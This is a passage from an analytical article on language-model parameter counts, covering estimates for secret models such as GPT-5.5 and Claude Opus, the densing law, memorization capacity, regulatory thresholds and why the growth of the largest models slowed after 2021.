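| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–29.0) | 1.5 (0.3–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 (1.8–15.8) | 1.4 (0.2–8.0) | 1.6 (0.5–5.1) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 (1.4–12.3) | 1.3 (0.2–7.6) | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.3–12.1) | 1.1 (0.2–6.5) | 0.7 (0.2–2.4) |

The estimates remain uncertain under the new scoring rule. In his reply, Li had already scored wrong answers as zero, which raised the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 trillion to 7.6 trillion parameters. He reports that dropping the doubtful questions changes estimates by less than 5 percent, so most of that difference must have another cause.

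Models of known size are a fairer test of the method. When Li left each open-weight model out of the fit and then estimated its size, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86 percent within a factor of three. Some were far off, such as about 490 billion parameters for a version of Nemotron that has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

Refusals cause a more systematic error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent of the questions in the fifth tier, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85 percent. A refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer, so a model that refuses often appears smaller than it is. Li's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is only 236 billion parameters. He treats such figures as lower bounds and does not take this one as evidence that Anthropic shrank the model.

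The revised scores don't rule out the older figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.1, which Li puts at 634 billion parameters. GPT-4 would then have about a third of its rumored 1.8 trillion, although the 90 percent range reaches roughly 2 trillion. GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent, which corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, nearly twice Erdil's estimate but just within the error he allowed.

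More open-weight models above a trillion parameters would help with these estimates, since Li's fit included very few. Researchers could now use Kimi K3, which has 2.78 trillion parameters, to test whether the fitted line is accurate in part of the range where he had to extrapolate.

### Claude Mythos and Grok

A claim that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had 10 trillion parameters spread widely in 2026 after a leak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a public data store. The draft described a new tier of models as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models." Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model, but Nolan's article gives no parameter count.

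The draft supports a ranking by size, since Opus was then the largest of Anthropic's three tiers, but not a specific parameter count, because Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Opus. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two leaked versions of the draft that differ only in what they call the model.

Within 48 hours, people on social media were claiming that the model had 10 trillion parameters, according to *Claude Mythos*, a blog post on solomonneas.dev. The post found the figure in neither Fortune's reporting nor Anthropic's official statements. AInauten, a news site, traced one version of the claim to an article on Geeky Gadgets and found no announcement or technical paper behind it. gentic.news attributed the figure to the leak, but the source it listed was an item titled "Claude Mythos 5: Most Powerful Model Ever!" None of these accounts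 identifies the person or document that first gave the number, so it is a rumor with no known basis.

Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, told a Baron Capital investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts the two earlier models at 3 trillion each (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports the speech). These sizes count as disclosed because Musk was in a position to know them, but he was speaking to investors, and Grok 5 was still in training.

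*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had given Grok 4 only 1.7 trillion parameters. Li's revised estimate is 2.0 trillion, but its range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion includes both that figure and Musk's. If Musk is right, Grok 3 was almost ten times the size of xAI's first model, Grok-1, which had 314 billion parameters and appeared 15 months earlier. Published model sizes, which stayed flat, would not reflect that growth.

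### How much growth could secrecy hide?

The table compares each figure with GPT-4's rumored 1.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Status | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion | estimated | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 400 billion | estimated | 0.2 |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | disclosed, disputed for Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4 to 5.3 trillion | estimated | 0.8 to 2.9 |
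| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 to 9.7 trillion | estimated | 0.8 to 5.4 |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | disclosed while in training | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos | 10 trillion | rumored | 5.6 |

The estimates of GPT-5.5's size imply anything from a decline of 6 percent a year to growth of 73 percent a year over the 37 months from GPT-4's release to April 2026. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's leading models have grown at all since GPT-4, but the old trend almost certainly did not continue. Ninefold yearly growth from Megatron-Turing NLG would have produced a model with about 10 quadrillion parameters by April 2026, a thousand times the figure rumored for Mythos.

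In one of two forecasts he made about these sizes in 2024, Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody can score this forecast properly, because the sizes are secret and he did not list which models would count. Musk's figure for Grok 3 supports the forecast. So does GPT-5's score on Li's test, which was 75.8 percent without extended reasoning, compared with 68.6 percent for GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 70.7 percent when it reasoned first but about 56 percent when it didn't, so it could count for or against the forecast.

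He also forecast a 60 percent chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared, a period that ends in 2028. Tenfold growth from Grok 3's 3 trillion parameters would require a model with 30 trillion. Grok 5 would be twice Grok 3's size, and Mythos, if the rumor is true, a little over three times.

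## What does a parameter count still predict?

A parameter count is now a poor guide to test scores, because developers keep getting the same scores from smaller models. It is still a fairly good guide to how many rare facts a model stores, and it largely determines how much memory the model needs. Training compute usually predicts test scores better, because it reflects both the model's size and the amount of training text. It can mislead too, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

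### The same score with fewer parameters

In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test, was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, according to *technical performance*, part of Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed that mark with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction.

The starting point is wrong, however, because Chinchilla scored above 67 percent in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is 18-fold, or about fourfold a year instead of twelvefold.

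Longer training can't explain even the smaller figure. The corrected version of DeepMind's loss formula gives a model with 3.8 billion parameters a reducible loss of about 0.22 from its limited size alone, however much text it trains on. GPT-3's total reducible loss was 0.19. A model of Phi-3-mini's size, trained on the kind of text DeepMind used, should therefore predict text worse than GPT-3. Better text, improved designs and text written by larger models probably account for much of the difference.

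Leaked test questions may account for some of it. When test questions on the web end up in training text, a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that leaking a set of mathematics problems raised the scores of models of up to 344 million parameters, but that further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Heavy overtraining might therefore make a small model's score more trustworthy, though these models were too small to show whether that holds for one like Phi-3-mini.

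Scores on harder tests have also risen for models of the same size. Li collected developers' published scores for open-weight models and fitted each test's scores to both model size and release date. The tests include GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions.

| Test | Models | R-squared with size alone | Points gained per month at fixed size |
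|---|---|---|---|
| Li's rare-fact test | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year among models of the same size. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so part of that gain comes from using more compute on each question. On the two factual tests, size explained about nine-tenths of the variation in scores, and the release date hardly mattered.

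### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure of how much ability a model gets from each parameter. They call it capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a standard reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

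To find the effective count, the team trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula for their loss on the answers to test questions. Most of these models were too small to score above chance, so the team used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. For any other model, they used the curve to convert its score back into a loss, then used the formula to calculate how many parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that loss.

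Xiao and colleagues did this for 29 open-weight models released since LLaMA, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They fitted a line to the highest density reached by each date:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

Here t is the number of days since LLaMA's release and A is about 0.007, so the density doubles every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or about 3.3 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls twelvefold a year, faster than the largest models grew between 2019 and 2021.

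One of the study's examples is MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which came out four months after Mistral-7B and matched or beat it with 35 percent of the parameters. A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covered 51 models up to April 2025 and put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University.

### Objections to the method

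Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing law "very suspect". They briefly object that the team behind it calibrated its measure on a family of tiny in-house models. The largest reference model had 0.8 billion parameters and trained on at most 60 tokens per parameter, or about 50 billion tokens. Estimating an effective size of 12 billion parameters at 1 trillion tokens therefore requires extrapolating 15-fold in model size and 20-fold in training text.

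They also ask why the law counts parameters and not compute, since developers have been spending ever more compute on small models. By the corrected loss formula, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would have the same loss as a model with 23 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Longer training alone would therefore give it a density of 2.9, even without better text or design. Xiao and colleagues measured a larger change, from below 0.1 for LLaMA to about 3 for the densest models, so longer training probably explains only part of it. They credit both more and better training text.

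The close fit, with an R-squared of 0.91 to 0.93, is also weaker evidence than it looks. The highest density so far can never fall, so a rising line will fit it fairly well. That maximum also tends to rise as developers release more models, even if the typical model doesn't improve.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and that some developers optimize their models for those tests. To limit this problem, they excluded models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but many developers now mix instruction data into the main training run. The team also had a stake in the result, because it develops the MiniCPM models and MiniCPM-3-4B was among the densest in the study.

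Pruning or distilling a model didn't reliably raise its density. Of the five pruned or distilled models that Xiao and colleagues compared with the larger originals, only Gemma 2 9B was denser. The researchers suspect that developers trained the other four too little after shrinking them.

The evidence supports a large fall in the number of parameters needed for a given score on common tests, but it doesn't establish the steady doubling time a forecaster would need.

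### Facts per parameter

Rare facts behave differently from most test answers, since a model can't work them out from other knowledge and has to store each one.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store by training them on invented biographies. (This is Yuanzhi Li, not the Bojie Li who devised the rare-fact test.) Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Storing one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, and storing all five facts takes about 47, plus a few more for the name.

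Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter across a range of sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold nearly 4 million biographies. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than enough to store the facts in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of 80,000 to 7 million parameters on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity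 only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The measured capacity per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had models memorize random labels and found a capacity of only about 0.8 bits per parameter. In all three studies, though, capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

The training text determines how much of its storage capacity a model uses. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless, storage of the useful facts fell by another factor of 20. Marking the useful passages, as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced that loss to a factor of two.

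On the rare-fact test, a model with ten times the parameters scores only about 16 percentage points higher, although it can store ten times as much. Li attributes this to how unevenly facts appear on the web. A few appear very often and a great many hardly at all, so each increase in size adds rarer facts than the one before. Models also gave the correct names of prominent places and institutions much more often than their founding years (73 against 47 percent), presumably because most pages that mention a famous bridge don't give the year it opened.

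### Rare facts over time

If the densing law applied to facts, newer models would score higher on Li's test of factual knowledge than older models of the same size. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points. Doubling density should have the same effect, so a doubling every 3.5 months would add 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

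Benjamin and Lawrence, who rejected Li's early size estimates for secret models, tried to overturn this result by adjusting for developer and model family, leaving out reasoning versions and changing the scoring. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero every time. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, which Xiao and colleagues had based on quite different tests.

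Newer models may refuse to answer more often, which could hide a real gain in knowledge. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the trend was also flat in the first version of the study, where a refusal scored better than a wrong answer. Reasoning before answering raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts these scores better than the active count, with an R-squared of 0.67 against 0.41. Benjamin and Lawrence think that comparison exaggerates the difference, because the active counts vary little, with most between 10 and 40 billion. In their analysis of the first version, size estimates based on the active count were only about 13 percent worse than those based on the total. Still, they found that a model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones held about as much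 knowledge as a dense model with 600 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that a model with 32 experts, which used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than a dense model with the same total.

The link between size and facts could weaken if developers stop caring about rare facts, since a model with a search engine can look up details such as when a bridge opened. One commenter on *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* doubted that training on the rarest knowledge would be worthwhile. If developers left it out, Li's test would increasingly underestimate model sizes.

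### Memory and price

Total parameters still determine how much memory a model needs. Developers can save memory by rounding each parameter to fewer bits, but the model may lose facts as a result. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss at 8 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits capacity fell from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. A gigabyte of memory therefore holds twice as many parameters at 4 bits as at 8, but about 30 percent less knowledge. They rounded their models after training, and models trained at low precision may lose less.

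A model's price follows its size only loosely. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reports that the price of a model scoring just over 60 percent on MMLU fell from about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a 286-fold drop. Size fell much less, by 18-fold from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini. Xiao and colleagues found a similar drop in price and attribute part of it to better software for running models.

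### Training compute as a predictor

Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so it can explain results that size alone can't. For example, Llama 3.1 8B matched the much larger Llama 2 70B on MMLU after training with a similar amount of compute.

But compute doesn't reflect how a developer divides it between model size and training text, which was the main difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. It also doesn't reflect improvements in text and design, which let later models do more with the same compute. Loss often predicts test scores more reliably than parameter count or compute, since models with the same loss on the same text tend to get similar scores whatever their size. However, loss is hard to compare across developers, and outsiders can't measure it for most models that are kept secret.

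GPT-5 is a more serious problem for compute as a predictor. OpenAI released it in August 2025, a little over five months after GPT-4.5, and presented it as the stronger model. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute, and attributes this to OpenAI's focus on further training of a smaller model after its main run. Ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, so the comparison rests on outside estimates.

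### Thresholds in law

American and European officials have used both measures, but they gave compute the larger role.

| Official text | Measure | Threshold | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | parameters | at least tens of billions | part of the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" |
| US executive order, October 2023 | compute | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | reporting to the government |
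| EU AI Act, 2024 | parameters | at least 1 billion | a sign that a model is general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | presumption of systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | compute | 10²³ FLOP | a sign that a model is general-purpose |

President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. Its size criterion would have covered Llama 2 70B but not Llama 3.1 8B, even though the two models have similar scores. A model also had to pose a serious risk to meet the order's definition.

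The EU's billion-parameter figure appears in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. The Commission's later guidelines use compute for the same purpose. A model with 1 billion parameters would reach the compute threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, while GPT-3 passed it in 2020 after training on 300 billion tokens.

Parameter count and training compute can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but its main training run used about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, while Llama's used almost four times that amount. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and parameter count is one of the criteria it may consider, along with the training data, test results and number of users.

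## Did the 2022 result end the trend, or was it already ending?

DeepMind's March 2022 result, which it tested by building the Chinchilla model, only partly deserves its usual credit for ending the race to build larger models. Growth in the largest dense models had already slowed by then, and training budgets were rising too slowly to sustain tenfold yearly growth, however they were spent. The result does explain why dense models then hardly grew while budgets kept rising. The later drop in the size of the leading models seems to have had more to do with the cost of serving many more users.

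### Growth before March 2022

The record size for dense models grew only about 2.2-fold a year between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021. PaLM, which Google trained before DeepMind published its result, raised the record by just 10 billion parameters. Google already had larger mixture-of-experts models, with over a trillion parameters, as Tech Brew (2022) pointed out that week. As a sign of rapid growth, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the largest dense model was just over three times the size of GPT-3 "from just two years ago," but that works out to less than twofold a year.

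OpenAI's own models slowed at the same point. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gives 117 million parameters for the original GPT and 175 billion for GPT-3 two years later, which is 39-fold growth a year. If GPT-4 has the rumored 1.8 trillion, growth over the next 34 months was 2.3-fold a year. Even that overstates the growth, because it compares GPT-3, a dense model, with the total parameter count of what was probably a mixture-of-experts model.

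A weakness of these rates is that they all start from GPT-3, which was unusually large for its date. A line through GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, the record holder just before GPT-3, rises 11-fold a year and reaches 970 billion parameters in October 2021, when Megatron-Turing NLG came out at a little over half that size. By April 2022 the line reaches 3.3 trillion, six times PaLM's size, but GPT-3 had been almost six times the size the line gives for its date. From sizes alone, someone could therefore have argued that GPT-3 had come early and that the old trend would resume. Training compute is better evidence against that view.

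### Where the added compute went

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so its yearly growth is the growth in parameters (N) multiplied by the growth in tokens (D). The table splits growth since GPT-3 this way.

| From GPT-3 to | Months | Parameters per year | Tokens per year | Compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 17 | 2.2-fold | 0.9-fold | 2.0-fold |
| PaLM, April 2022 | 23 | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
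| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 50 | 1.2-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2-fold |

Limited growth in compute, not the use of more text, held down the size of Megatron-Turing NLG. Microsoft and Nvidia used only 2.7 times as much compute as OpenAI had for GPT-3. Calculating the compute from GPU speed and time per batch gives a higher figure, 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but that is still growth of only 2.5-fold a year.

Software wasn't the obstacle either. Microsoft had shown a trillion-parameter model running in September 2020. NVIDIA also ran models of up to a trillion parameters on its Selene supercomputer, but only for a few hundred iterations, to measure their speed. Fully training one would have taken the machine months.

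After 2022, developers put most of their additional compute into training on more text rather than into adding parameters. Meta used about 120 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. With GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, that compute would have trained a model with 21 trillion parameters. This shift is the strongest evidence that the 2022 result ended the trend, although Google had already begun using more text before the result was public, training PaLM on 780 billion tokens.

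### What budgets could support

Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable AI models of all kinds had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Among the ten largest language models at any date, growth was faster at first and slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020. The 90 percent interval for the date of that slowdown runs from April 2019 to December 2021, all before DeepMind's 2022 result.

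Epoch AI explains the trend as language models catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. In 2017 they used far less compute than those systems, so their developers could expand quickly on existing hardware. By about the time of GPT-3, language models were among the largest systems, and further growth depended on companies buying more chips and waiting for better ones. Epoch AI's November 2026 update still puts growth in compute since 2020 at fivefold a year, and growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year.

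Tenfold yearly growth in parameters would have required compute to grow much faster than that. With the number of tokens fixed, compute must also grow tenfold. Under Kaplan's rule, where size grows as C^0.73, it must grow 10^(1/0.73), or 23-fold. Under the 2022 rule, where size grows as the square root of compute, it must grow a hundredfold. The table shows how much dense models can grow under various budgets, including the low and high ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for language models since mid-2020.

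| Compute growth per year | Parameters, tokens fixed | Parameters, Kaplan's rule | Parameters, 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1-fold (low end) | 3.1-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 4-fold | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 7.3-fold (high end) | 7.3-fold | 4.3-fold | 2.7-fold |

No entry reaches tenfold, so the trend in dense models would have ended even if nobody had questioned Kaplan's rule. This applies less to mixture-of-experts models, because developers can add experts with little extra arithmetic. Their total parameter counts could have kept rising quickly for as long as developers were willing to pay for the memory.

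Extrapolating compute would also have worked much better than extrapolating parameter count. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming four- to fivefold growth a year, Epoch AI calculated that the largest model of March 2023 should have used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. Tenfold yearly growth in parameters from the same starting point gives 119 trillion parameters, 66 times GPT-4's rumored size.

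### The same budgets without the 2022 result

To compare the two causes, suppose that compute had grown four- to fivefold a year from Megatron-Turing NLG onward, and that developers had divided it in one of three ways.

| How developers divide compute | Dense model size, October 2023 | Dense model size, October 2026 | 100 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens fixed at 270 billion | 8.5 to 13 trillion | 540 to 1,700 trillion | 2025 |
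| Kaplan's rule | 4.0 to 5.6 trillion | 83 to 190 trillion | 2026 |
| 2022 rule, 20 tokens per parameter | 340 to 420 billion | 2.7 to 4.7 trillion | 2030 to 2031 |

Tenfold yearly growth would have reached 53 quadrillion parameters in October 2026. Limited budgets would have cut that by a factor of roughly 300 to 600 even if developers had kept to Kaplan's rule. The 2022 rule cuts it by a further factor of 30 to 40. Budgets therefore explain more of the gap between the tenfold trend and what developers could have built. The new rule still had a large effect, since it moved the projected date of a 100-trillion-parameter model from about 2026 to the 2030s.

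This comparison assumes compute would have grown at the same rate however developers used it, which is doubtful. If developers had kept building oversized models with small gains over GPT-3, investors might have lost interest and budgets might have grown more slowly. Kaplan's rule might not have lasted anyway, because Kaplan and his colleagues expected their formulas to conflict at around a trillion parameters.

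### PaLM 2 as a test

If the 2022 result changed what developers built, a company that had already trained a very large model should have followed it with a smaller one trained on more text. Google did this with PaLM 2, announced in May 2023. On its web page *PaLM 2*, Google attributes the model's smaller size to compute-optimal scaling, which it describes as growing the model and the dataset in proportion.

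Google did not disclose the size of PaLM 2. CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* reports that the company trained it on almost five times as much text as PaLM. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* gives 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. Computing took the token count from CNBC, so the two articles do not independently confirm that figure.

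| | PaLM | PaLM 2 (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | 340 billion |
| Tokens | 780 billion | 3.6 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Best size at 20 tokens per parameter | 145 billion | 247 billion |

If these figures are right, Google used 2.9 times as much compute for a model 37 percent smaller, so a shortage of compute can't explain the smaller size. Under Kaplan's rule, that much added compute would have led to a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters.

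The cost of running the model might explain why PaLM 2 is smaller than PaLM, since Google also lists faster inference and a lower serving cost among its advantages. But a company concerned mainly with serving costs would normally choose a model smaller than the compute-optimal size, and PaLM 2's reported 340 billion parameters are more than the 247 billion that the 2022 rule gives. This favors Google's own explanation, that it aimed for the compute-optimal size, though not decisively, since Google may have measured a different best ratio of parameters to training data for its own text and design.

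Google and DeepMind belong to the same parent company, so PaLM 2 is weak evidence of a change across the industry. Meta's work is better evidence, because Meta described the 2022 rule in its first LLaMA paper, while arguing for training small models longer, and later repeated DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why the leading models shrank after GPT-4

Slower growth and shrinking models need different explanations, because both Kaplan's rule and the 2022 rule call for larger models as compute rises. Erdil's article for Epoch AI is about the reversal after GPT-4, when OpenAI and Anthropic moved to models he estimated were several times smaller. He gives four causes, listed here with their timing.

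| Cause | When it mattered | Effect on model size |
|---|---|---|
| Change from Kaplan's rule to the 2022 rule | from March 2022 | one drop, then slower growth |
| Jump in demand for inference | from the end of 2022 | a drop, through overtraining and distillation |
| Long reasoning before answers | from late 2024 | pressure to shrink |
| Expensive synthetic data | growing by late 2024 | slower growth |

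None of these causes can account for the slow growth of 2020 and 2021, because they all came later. Erdil wasn't trying to explain that period. He took the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as the trend, and calculated that it would have led to a model of close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024. (A rate of 2.3-fold a year gives 7.7 trillion.)

The 2022 rule can explain only part of the fall in parameter counts after GPT-4. For a training budget like GPT-4's, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule gives a dense model with about 410 billion parameters. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has around 200 billion, and OpenAI's total budget presumably had not shrunk by then, so something besides training efficiency must have favored a small model.

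Demand for inference fits the timing best. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and Erdil thinks demand then far exceeded what companies had expected. The idea of designing a model around inference costs was older than this surge, since Meta had already done so with LLaMA before GPT-4 came out, but the surge gave every large provider a reason to act on it. Reasoning models came too late to be the main cause. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, four months before its first reasoning models, though the company may already have been preparing for them. The use of synthetic data is harder to date, and it gives developers no strong reason to shrink a model.

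Erdil regarded the change of rule as a one-time effect and doubted that demand would jump so sharply again. His explanation is consistent with the larger models that appeared later, such as Grok 3 and Kimi K3, which are hard to reconcile with the view that the 2022 result ended growth permanently.

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman said the industry was at "the end of the era" of giant models and would improve models in other ways. Frank Landymore reports in Futurism that Altman compared the growth in model size to the "gigahertz race in chips" of the 1990s and 2000s, when manufacturers competed to advertise the highest clock speed (cycles per second). According to The Decoder, Altman added that hardly anyone now cares about the clock speed of a phone's chip, although the chip is far more powerful than those older processors.

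Parameter count resembles processor clock speed in that both were inputs that buyers had come to treat as measures of quality. But the two trends ended for different reasons. Clock speeds stopped rising largely because faster chips ran too hot, a physical limit that chipmakers couldn't avoid by spending more. Developers could still build larger language models, but had found better uses for the money.

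Altman also acknowledged that parameter counts might keep rising, a qualification missing from the headline *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023). Altman had inside knowledge of OpenAI's plans, and the smaller GPT-4o fits what he said. But he was playing down a number that OpenAI had just stopped publishing, and he spoke more than a year after DeepMind's result, so his remark is better evidence that a change was already under way than that he foresaw it.

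### What a careful forecaster could have known in 2021

The slowdown was visible by October 2021. NVIDIA's post announcing Megatron-Turing NLG included a chart of model sizes over time, and people discussing it online noticed that the new model fell well below a line through the earlier ones. Others replied that GPT-3 had been far above the line and that the pandemic might have delayed its successors. Someone answered that the new model fell below even a line drawn without GPT-3. They were arguing from very few models, and the sizes alone didn't settle the disagreement.

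Cost was a stronger argument. One person in that discussion pointed out that the price of computing had once fallen tenfold every 4 years but now took 10 to 16 years to do so. At the slower pace, tenfold yearly growth in compute requires spending to grow about eightfold a year. Julien Simon had just estimated that the hardware to train Megatron-Turing NLG cost close to $100 million. With eightfold yearly growth, the hardware to train one model would cost $50 billion or more by October 2024. Prices have since fallen faster than this commenter expected. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, but even at that rate the hardware would cost about $30 billion.

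A forecaster could also have known not to count all parameters alike. When researchers were compiling an early dataset of parameter counts, a reader told them to track mixture-of-experts models separately. The reader also suggested plotting compute instead of parameter count, which would have removed much of the apparent growth from GPT-3 to Switch.

There were also hints that size might not remain the best use of compute. An appendix to Kaplan's paper mentioned that a smaller model is useful when the cost of inference matters. In December 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that DeepMind's Gopher was more accurate on many tasks than existing very large models, some of which had more parameters. This was a reason to distrust rankings by size, but not yet a reason to expect smaller models, because Gopher was still larger than GPT-3.

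The error in Kaplan's rule was much harder to foresee. In the same discussion of Megatron-Turing NLG, a well-informed commenter wrote that existing text collections were already large enough and that a developer's compute determined the right model size. That was the accepted view, and measuring how wrong it was would have taken hundreds of training runs.

A careful forecast from that time would therefore have combined realistic budgets with Kaplan's rule. Epoch AI later found that, among models from before GPT-3, compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest. Under Kaplan's rule, those rates give 2.3- to 4.1-fold growth in size a year, or a dense model of about 3 to 9 trillion parameters by October 2023. The median Metaculus forecast for GPT-4, 3.6 trillion, was in that range. The tenfold line gives 53 trillion for the same month. The largest dense model published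 by then was PaLM, with 540 billion, so the careful forecast would have been 5 to 16 times too high and the tenfold line about 100 times too high.
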